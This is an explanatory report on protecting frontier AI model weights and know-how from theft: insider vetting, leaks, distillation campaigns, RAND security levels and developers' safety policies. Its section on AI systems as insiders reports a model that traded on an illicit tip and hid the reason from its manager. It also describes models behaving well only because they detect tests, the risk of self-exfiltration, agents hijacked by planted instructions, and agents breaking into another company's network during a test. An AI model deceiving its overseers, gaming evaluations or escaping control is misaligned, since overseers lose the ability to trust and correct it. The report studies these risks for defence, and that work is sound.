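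### The dispute over vetting

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in aerospace. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* went further and called for security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Some officials in the Trump administration see the employment of Chinese nationals as a weakness in itself.

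The best argument for scrutinizing foreign nationals more closely is that even honest employees can be pressured through family abroad. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and an engineer in California with parents in Shanghai is easier to threaten than a colleague whose whole family lives in the United States.

MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China, and 37 percent had taken them in the United States. A company that excluded researchers with first degrees from China would lose a large part of its research staff. Many of them might go to work for Chinese competitors and legally take what they know with them.

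The China Initiative, a US Department of Justice programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, also had discouraging results. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reviewed the cases and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted by then. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. People who feel like suspects are probably less willing to tell a security officer that someone has approached them.

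Aerospace-style rules might not have stopped the two engineers above, Ding and Alfozan, because both had green cards and American export controls generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Abouammo, the Twitter employee, was an American citizen. The three cases show that a citizenship test is a poor filter, but they are too few to show which group is riskier, especially since investigators may look harder at some groups than at others.

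Screening for something as rare as spying also produces many false alarms. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. Even with generous assumptions about its accuracy, a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 honest employees. If it were set to flag only about 40 honest employees, it would miss eight of the spies. Background checks work differently, but any imperfect test for a rare trait has the same problem. Martin and Mercer, who favour personnel security, admit that only limited evidence supports many of its established practices.

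All this supports vetting by role. A company could check everyone with access to the weights, regardless of nationality, repeat the checks every few years, and help employees whose relatives come under pressure. If the list has only 20 or 50 people, a false alarm leads to a conversation with one person instead of an investigation of hundreds. Vetting by role still misses researchers who know valuable methods but have no access to the weights. No one seems to have a good solution for this, and Anthropic's own security standard leaves out some insiders.

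### AI systems as insiders

Martin and Mercer's main proposal is to extend the idea of an insider to AI. They write that their definition works for AI too if "person" is replaced with "entity". An AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, may have permission to read a company's files, run code and send messages. It can do harm if its goals are wrong or if an outsider subverts it, for example with covert prompts or poisoned training data. Martin and Mercer complain that personnel-security specialists mostly aren't thinking about AI insiders and that AI experts mostly aren't thinking about insider risk.

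The second half of that complaint is a little unfair, because alignment researchers had worried for years about AI systems that work against their operators. Some of the interest in egress limits came from fear that a model might copy itself out. The personnel specialists add decades of practice in giving access to people they can't fully trust.

Martin and Mercer's examples include an experiment in which a model received an illicit tip about a stock, traded on it, and hid the reason from its manager. They caution that a model can behave this way without intending to deceive as a human would. The company suffers the same loss either way, but the difference affects the remedy, because there is no reason to expect fear of prison to restrain a model as it may restrain an engineer.

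Some controls for human insiders also work well for AI agents. A company can give an agent access to only the files a task requires, log everything it does, and run thousands of integrity tests on it without harming staff morale. However, a capable model may detect a test and behave well for that reason.

Others carry over badly because agents are often copies of one another. If 50 agents run on the same weights, and there is a 2 percent chance that those weights contain a hidden flaw, then there is a 2 percent chance that all 50 are compromised at once. Nevo's 50 employees, by comparison, had almost a two-thirds chance of including at least one leaker. Requiring two agents to approve each action would not protect against the flaw, since both would share it. Because the agents read different documents, an attacker could also hijack just one of them with a malicious instruction.

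An agent can also make a human insider more effective. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials. Getting the same information once meant asking colleagues, one of whom might have wondered why. But colleagues forget conversations, while software can keep a record for investigators to read later.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's network during a security test, which made the problem much more concrete. OpenAI then paused some of its training while it strengthened its controls, and the companies' security teams began spending more of their time containing the companies' own models.

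## What has been stolen so far

As of late November 2026, no one has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from the company that trained it. The weights that have leaked came from people or companies entrusted with a copy. Outsiders have also read internal discussions, used a restricted model without permission and collected billions of tokens of model output.

### Leaked weights

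Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each downloader passes the file on to others. Meta could ask individual websites to delete their copies, but there was no central server to shut down. Within about another week, hobbyists had the smallest model running on a laptop.

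Whoever leaked LLaMA's weights didn't have to break into anything, because any approved researcher could pass them on, so the leak is poor evidence about how well Meta protected its own servers. It also seems to have done little harm, since LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models of the time and Meta published the weights of its successor in July 2023.

The French company Mistral lost a model in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed its answers were much like those of Mistral's own models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but can't prevent one.

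Few other cases were well known when Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. According to Alper's Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their model weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a Chinese theft could erase the American lead with one click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

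Alper added that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. The companies did not immediately comment, and none seems to have published an answer since. Khanna is the senior minority member of the House committee on China, so he can't force them to reply.

A few weeks later, there was another possible case, this time involving criminals. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two break-ins that month at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered the first on 6 October. Its investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money and had taken billing details and "secrets", the keys that let people and programs into other systems. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg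 report, adds that the group accessed some partially created AI models.

The second group of attackers, whom nobody has identified, got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October they entered the development systems and ran their own program there. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data.

It is unclear whose weights these were. Fireworks mainly offers open models, which anyone can download, but customers also adapt them with their own data. The partially created models were probably intermediate versions from that work. If so, the thieves may have gained something of commercial value, but probably no dangerous ability beyond what was already freely available. "Compromised" may mean only that the attackers could have copied the files. Even so, this looks like the clearest public case of outsiders breaking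 into a company and reaching weights that its customers wanted to keep private.

The damage also spread beyond Fireworks. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that someone took their personal data. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said an attacker started with an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks, found more credentials, and used them to publish a malicious extension. Programmers install such extensions on their machines, so a theft from one supplier can endanger companies that never dealt with that supplier.

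### A restricted model in the wrong hands

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small group of companies, including Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before hackers had anything similar. According to Fortune (2026), a handful of people in a private Discord channel gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. The channel's members gather information about unreleased models. They kept using Mythos and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration, The Next Web reported.

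Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no sign that the intruders had reached Anthropic's own systems. It did not confirm that the access had happened, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The access was very probably real, though, because a live demonstration is hard to fake.

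Nobody has suggested that the group copied the weights. Its members could query Mythos, but Anthropic could still close the account, and the model kept whatever safeguards it had. Even so, their access was a serious failure for a programme meant to give defenders a head start, because if a few enthusiasts could get in through a contractor on the first day, an intelligence service presumably could too.

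### Internal information

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They told neither the public nor the FBI, because they believed that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The breach became public in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it.

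OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual. But a private individual can sell what he takes, and a company has no good way to check whether he did.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five anonymous people who said staff had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, and some staff thought a foreign government could obtain this information fairly easily. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Still, the five people's account is consistent with the forum intrusion and with Alfozan's alleged use of an internal tool to look up executives' meetings.

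Anthropic has a similar weak point. Thezvi reports in *AI #192*, a newsletter on AI, that in October 2026 red teamers used flaws in third-party products to get into Slack, the messaging service Anthropic's staff use. They did no harm. A company's chat channels probably hold much of what a spy would want to know about its next model, and OpenAI also relies on Slack.

### Outputs collected by rivals

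Far more is publicly known about distillation, which doesn't require a break-in. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

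The American developers don't offer their services in China, so the six companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of middlemen who forward requests and hide their origin. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another, and other software checked the answers for signs that the provider had deliberately made them worse. MiniMax tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

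The collected answers then become training text. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the developer adjusts the new model to reduce

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the new model gives to each token of the answer. The sum falls as the new model becomes more likely to write what the original wrote. Nothing in this calculation uses the original's weights, so it works just as well if those weights sit in a perfectly sealed building.

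An egress limit wouldn't help either. One campaign might plausibly collect ten billion tokens, which a service that writes a million tokens a second produces in under three hours. Spread over six months, the campaign would account for about one token in every 1,600, and each of those would look like part of an answer to a paying customer. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $150,000 in total.

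#### How good the evidence is

The agencies name models, companies and periods, but they don't publish the logs or account records behind the accusations. Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after both DeepSeek models. They may mean later updates of V3 and R1, but then the period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it required no deception.

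In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, or about seven a day if spread over three months. Many ordinary users make more than that, which helps explain why examining one account at a time may reveal nothing. Both companies would benefit from restrictions on cheaper rivals, so their claims deserve some caution.

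China denies the accusation. Large-scale distillation very probably did happen, because several American companies and agencies report it and it would have been cheap and useful. It is much less certain how much of China's progress it explains. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions used to train a frontier model, though they can still matter a lot because a few good examples late in training can change a model's behaviour more than a huge number of web pages. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot offered Kimi K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in those last stages.

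The argument over DeepSeek's costs has the same problem. The agencies call its published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data, but at the prices above, that cost would hardly change the total. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to a much bigger omission, which DeepSeek itself disclosed. The figure covers only the final training run, and analysts have put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

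American officials have been inconsistent about how good the copies are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. Both statements can be true if the copies do well on public tests and worse elsewhere. The Washington Examiner also described the campaigns as cracking into American networks, which confuses distillation with a break-in and would lead readers to expect the wrong defences.

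#### Defences against distillation

Providers can look for accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. They can also make the answers less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several ways the agencies suggest, such as showing less of the model's reasoning, varying its style, or switching suspected accounts to a weaker model without telling them. However, a legitimate customer who works odd hours may get worse answers and never learn why.

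A model's reasoning is especially valuable to a rival because it shows how to reach an answer. OpenAI had a flaw in compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found that the flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

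OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect distillation, which makes sense because a single campaign can target all three. House Republicans have also proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would sanction Chinese and Russian offenders (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). The word "theft" is debatable, because the companies sold the answers and the agencies' stated complaint is that the buyers broke the terms of use and hid who they were. The label matters less for safety than the fact that distillation produces another capable model whose safeguards the original developer doesn't control.

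### Methods

The forum intrusion, Linwei Ding's uploads and the alleged recordings at OpenAI all concern know-how rather than weights. In July 2026 RAND extended its security framework to cover this kind of loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly, including network design, methods for cleaning training data and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run.

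An idea is harder to guard than a file, mainly because it can be so small. A 2,000-word description takes up about 12 kilobytes. If a network limits outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, sending out a 2-terabyte weights file would take over six years, while sending out the description would take just over a second. A thief may not need the network at all, since he can remember the idea. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

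Using a method also requires many people to know it, so it spreads through the company. Outsiders can sometimes work it out from how a product behaves. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

The value of a stolen method can be estimated very roughly. RAND cites research on models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival who is t months behind in methods then needs

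2^(t/8)

times as much computing as the leader to reach the same result. For a rival one year behind, that is 2.8 times as much, and for one two years behind it is eight times. Stealing everything the leader knows would remove this handicap, and the thief could use the methods again on the next model. But the thief still has to train that model, while stolen weights are useful at once.

RAND lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. It carried over 38 from its report on weights, changing some, and added six. The new ones are watching a company from outside, watching it from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning it from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. The experts thought that even an amateur could use several of the 44, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems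 and former employees. These attacks rely on the defender's mistakes, so they require little skill.

The scores are less firm than those in the 2024 report. Twenty experts contributed, ten of them in person at a workshop in May 2025. They judged whether each attack vector was feasible, and RAND converted their combined answers to a scale of one to five. A high score therefore seems to reflect how many experts thought an attack was feasible rather than how likely it was to succeed.

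RAND's five insight security levels match the five classes of attacker described earlier and add to the measures for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that each person knows only a part. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own access lists, a ban on personal devices in AI research and an insider threat programme. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts foreign travel and shields rooms against radio signals. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

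This would be very hard on researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. Few companies are likely to go beyond the third level unless a government makes them. The experts argued about the physical measures in particular. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while most people from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Although the experts may simply have been defending what they know, someone who has spent a career bugging rooms has better reason than most to know how well it works.

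### Lessons from earlier espionage

Security practitioners have had few thefts from AI companies to point to, so they argue from other fields. Four cases come up often.

Press reports in 2009 said that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter's design, but not the most sensitive parts, which were on computers without an internet connection. The theft is therefore some evidence that isolating computers from the internet protects the data on them, although people usually cite it as proof that states can steal anything.

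Operation Aurora is the closest comparison, because one of its victims, Google, is now a frontier AI company. In January 2010 Google disclosed that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other large companies. The attackers used a zero-day in Internet Explorer. A few of the other companies, such as Adobe, came forward, but most did not.

In 2015 the American government admitted that hackers had taken records on about 22 million people from its personnel office. Officials blamed China. The office had been slow to adopt basic protections such as two-factor login, so the breach is weak evidence about how secure a company with those protections would be. It matters for AI mostly because the records included security clearance applications, in which people must list their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. That information is very useful to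 someone who wants to recruit or blackmail them, and some of them may now work on securing AI.

Lapsus$, a gang that included British teenagers and was not working for a state, broke into the chipmaker Nvidia in February 2022. It claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data, which would be about two thirds the size of the Kimi K3 download. Nvidia confirmed the loss of employee passwords and some proprietary information. A company that planned only for attacks by intelligence services would have overlooked a group like this.

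These four cases show that capable attackers want valuable technology, can move very large amounts of data and sometimes succeed against organisations with large security budgets. They can't show how likely a theft from an AI company is, because people remember the attacks that succeeded and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

Weights are probably harder to steal than these earlier cases suggest, but more useful to a thief who succeeds. Thousands of engineers at many contractors had to read parts of the F-35's design, while hardly anyone needs to copy a weights file, so a determined company can defend it better. But a country that steals aircraft plans still faces years of work on engines, materials and factories, whereas someone who steals weights needs only a rack of processors.

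### How much the silence proves

The lack of a known theft from a frontier developer could mean that the defences have worked, that nobody capable has tried hard, or that a thief got away unnoticed. A state that had stolen the weights would want to keep the theft secret. A company that noticed would have commercial reasons to stay quiet too, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a much smaller loss.

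Some arithmetic shows how little the silence proves. Let p be the chance, before looking at the news, that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and let r be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Given that nothing has become public, the chance of a theft is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 30 percent, companies detect 60 percent of thefts, and a third of the detected thefts become public. Then r is 20 percent, and the silence lowers the chance of a theft only from 30 to about 26 percent, so anyone who was worried before still has reason to be. But the silence can never raise the chance above p, so it is also a mistake to treat it as a sign that the spies are skilled.

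If every detected theft became public, r would be 60 percent and the chance of an unknown theft would fall to about 15 percent. If companies also detected 90 percent of thefts, that chance would fall to about 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why better detection and honest disclosure help much more together than separately.

Governments may know more than they have published. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models has a classified annex, though nothing public suggests it concerns stolen weights.

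Current law requires companies to disclose little of this information. American companies with listed shares must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This rule already covers Google and Meta, and it would cover Anthropic, which filed for a listing in October 2026, once its shares trade. But the attorney general can delay a report that would endanger national security, and a theft of frontier weights is perhaps the most likely reason for such a delay. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, which may happen long after the theft or never.

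The list of known attempts that Khanna requested would help, but a long list might only show that a company is good at detecting them. Results from tests in which a company hires a skilled team to copy its weights would be more informative. If the company noticed nine out of ten attempts, its not reporting any real thefts would be some evidence that none had happened, but if it noticed only two, it would be almost no evidence. Publishing such results could help attackers choose a target, so companies might reasonably give them in confidence to a government agency, which would publish only a summary.

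## What companies have promised and what they have reached

AI companies disclose very little about attempts to steal their weights, but several have published frontier safety policies that promise stronger security if their models become dangerous enough. Under these policies, a company sets a capability threshold, such as being able to give someone with an undergraduate science degree serious help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. If the model crosses the threshold, or the company can't show that it doesn't, stricter protections apply. Weaker models need only ordinary security, so the company can put off the expensive measures until a theft could do serious harm.

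The company runs the tests, decides what the results mean, and writes the standard it has to meet, which it can also change. In May 2025 Anthropic used this discretion twice in eight days, first to loosen a security requirement and then to apply the looser version earlier than it had to.

### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic called its standards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. RAND's levels depend on which attackers a company wants to stop, while an ASL depends on what the model can do and covers misuse by customers as well as theft. ASL-2 security was meant to stop opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 security was meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

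Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. According to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not yet determined whether the model needed this level of protection. It had been able to rule out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. This was the right way to err, because unnecessary protection costs money and causes some inconvenience, but a company can't undo the theft of its weights.

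Most of the more than 100 security measures were good practices borrowed from other careful companies. In a longer report on the activation, Anthropic said that employees who need access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved programs. Engineers must sign changes to the most sensitive code, and some of those changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time but gives it a small part in protecting its own weights.

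The more unusual measure was an egress limit, a cap on the data leaving the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called the limit preliminary and expected it to become low enough "over time" to make an unnoticed theft very difficult, so it was presumably not that low yet. Setting it up had already helped in another way, because staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why.

Anthropic also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related jobs, at the low end of the 5 to 10 percent it had predicted. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Every large organisation has such exceptions, but an attacker needs only one, and outsiders don't know how many Anthropic had.

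#### The attackers it covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and "basic" insiders. It covers state-sponsored groups only when they attack many targets indiscriminately, so a state that singles out Anthropic is out of scope.

The standard also excludes some of Anthropic's own employees. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's list of revisions. That day, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. The policy defines a basic insider as someone without even temporary access to systems that process model weights, so the standard doesn't require Anthropic to stop the employees best placed to steal them.

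Anthropic called the revision minor. Within days, a critic replied that a company shouldn't quietly weaken a requirement at the last minute so that it can meet it. Anthropic can fairly answer that describing its defences accurately is better than making a promise it can't keep, and that the two-person rule applies to everyone, sophisticated or not. The company also said it would keep working on defences against sophisticated insiders. But outsiders can't plan around a requirement that the company may change a week before it takes effect.

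How many people the exclusion covers is also unclear. In a later online dispute, one participant had assumed it meant 50 to 100 people, then found that the definition under discussion seemed to include 2,000 to 3,000. Part of the disagreement was about whether staff at the cloud companies that house the processors count as insiders or suppliers. The number matters because, if each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal the weights, the chance that at least one would try would be about 7 percent with 75 people and 92 percent with 2,500.

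Because RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, a company can meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

### What changed in version 3

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first discussed "containment", which included preventing a model from copying itself out as well as keeping thieves out. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 changes, pointed out that the second version dealt only with security against theft.

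Every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before the third was based on a commitment to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic summarised it as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company would have had to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Nobody could say in advance how demanding that would be, because the higher levels were not yet specified. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood more capable models better.

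In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. The policy now lists, in two columns, what the company expects to do whatever its competitors do and what it recommends for the entire industry.

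Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For its own models, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which is a much lower minimum.

The recommendation is strictest for models that could automate AI research. One test is whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is whether AI has plausibly doubled the speed of progress. If computing and better methods normally make training 9 times as effective each year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one and make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

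At that point, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights wouldn't make even teams backed by top-tier states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also wants protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. But it treats this as roughly equivalent to SL4, which RAND designed to stop the standard operations of capable states. A model that could do a whole company's research would surely be a top priority for a foreign intelligence service, and SL5 is the level needed to stop top-priority operations.

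Anthropic's own plan for such models includes "moonshot" research on security, which had begun by April 2026, and comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour. The company publishes detailed goals in a roadmap and grades itself on them, but it calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and doesn't promise to reach a particular security level.

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic is more candid about what one company can do. The old promise was also less firm than many readers thought, since Anthropic could always revise it. But Anthropic had valued the old policy as a "forcing function" that made its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. A goal that the company can miss and then explain puts less pressure on the people who want to launch.

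### What other companies have promised

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for a model that substantially increases someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo objected that SL2 stops neither organised criminals nor insiders. The criticism is fair, and SL2 is also weaker than ASL-3, which covers the same kind of danger. But the same document recommended SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of AI research teams, so the company did take the threat from states seriously where it thought the stakes were highest.

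OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". Nevo found that it does not commit OpenAI to any concrete security measure, benchmark or process, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. An appendix lists controls such as outside audits, but only as examples. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

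Meta's February 2025 framework calls for stopping development of a model with critical risks and letting only a few experts access it. It promises protection against hacking only where technically feasible and commercially practicable, and the commercial condition could excuse almost any omission. xAI's August 2025 policy names a "motivated non-state actor" as the attacker but leaves out states.

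| Policy | Trigger | Required protection | Attackers named | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Serious help with mass-casualty weapons for people with basic technical training | More than 100 controls | Non-state groups, untargeted state attacks, basic insiders | Audits and penetration tests |
| Anthropic, own plan, July 2026 | Ability to replace scarce experts in designing new weapons | At least ASL-3 | As for ASL-3 | Yearly review of procedures; fuller review in some cases |
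| Anthropic, advice to industry, July 2026 | Ability to automate AI research | Roughly SL4 | The strongest plausible attackers, including top-tier states and insiders | Third parties who judge each developer's case |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, as read by Nevo | Substantial help in causing a mass-casualty event | SL2 | Professional opportunists | The outside reviews that SL2 includes |
| OpenAI, 2025, as read by Nevo | Significantly more likely biological or chemical terrorism | Nothing concrete | None | None promised |

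Companies revise these documents often, so comparisons of particular versions soon go out of date, but differences in how the promises are worded may last longer. A tester can much more easily show that a promise is false if it names an attacker than if it offers only "appropriate" security.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the buildings that house it. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, explains what that means. A signatory has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code also asks for background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights. If someone steals the weights, the company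 has five days to report it.

A company doesn't have to meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This follows the same reasoning as the safety case for guarding weights. But companies choose how ambitious their security goal is, and the code doesn't require SL4 or SL5. Meta declined to sign the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum standard for that protection. Developers may redact details whose publication would weaken their security. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own published framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows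 California's approach.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, the law doesn't cover a new model during the months when only its developer has it, which is when a theft would give the thief the longest head start.

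### Which level companies have reached

In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish made what he called an informed guess that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3, though he thought the level varied quite a bit between companies. He also expected that a state had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, but said the models of the time were too weak for this to be a catastrophe.

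Fifteen months later, Thiergart gave a slightly higher estimate in *Security*. She thought most companies were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, and that a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4. Some were still far below that. She worked closely with the companies but stressed that this was her own estimate. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team, so they had better information than most people. They were also arguing for more work on security, which may have influenced their estimates.

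If both estimates were right, the typical company moved up by perhaps half a level in that time. Each level is much harder to reach than the one before, so that pace is unlikely to continue up to SL5.

The most recent company statement is an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November 2026. Mathur summarises it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar ones. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which should give attackers fewer ways in through the supply chain. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Johnson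 (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

This is better evidence of effort than any published policy. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when, as Amodei noted, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The restricted clusters also sound like a step towards SL4. But Anthropic hasn't said which attackers they would stop, and no outside body appears to have publicly confirmed that any frontier company meets a particular RAND level.

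Amodei also said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was representative of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. One way to estimate the remainder is to run two independent searches and see how much they overlap. If the first finds a issues, the second finds b, and both find the same m, the total is roughly

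a × b / m

If two searches each find 12,000 flaws and 6,000 of those are the same, together they have found 18,000 of an estimated 24,000, so about 6,000 remain. If each finds 17,000 and 16,000 are the same, they have again found 18,000, but only about 60 remain. Both estimates of what remains are probably too low, because two searches tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

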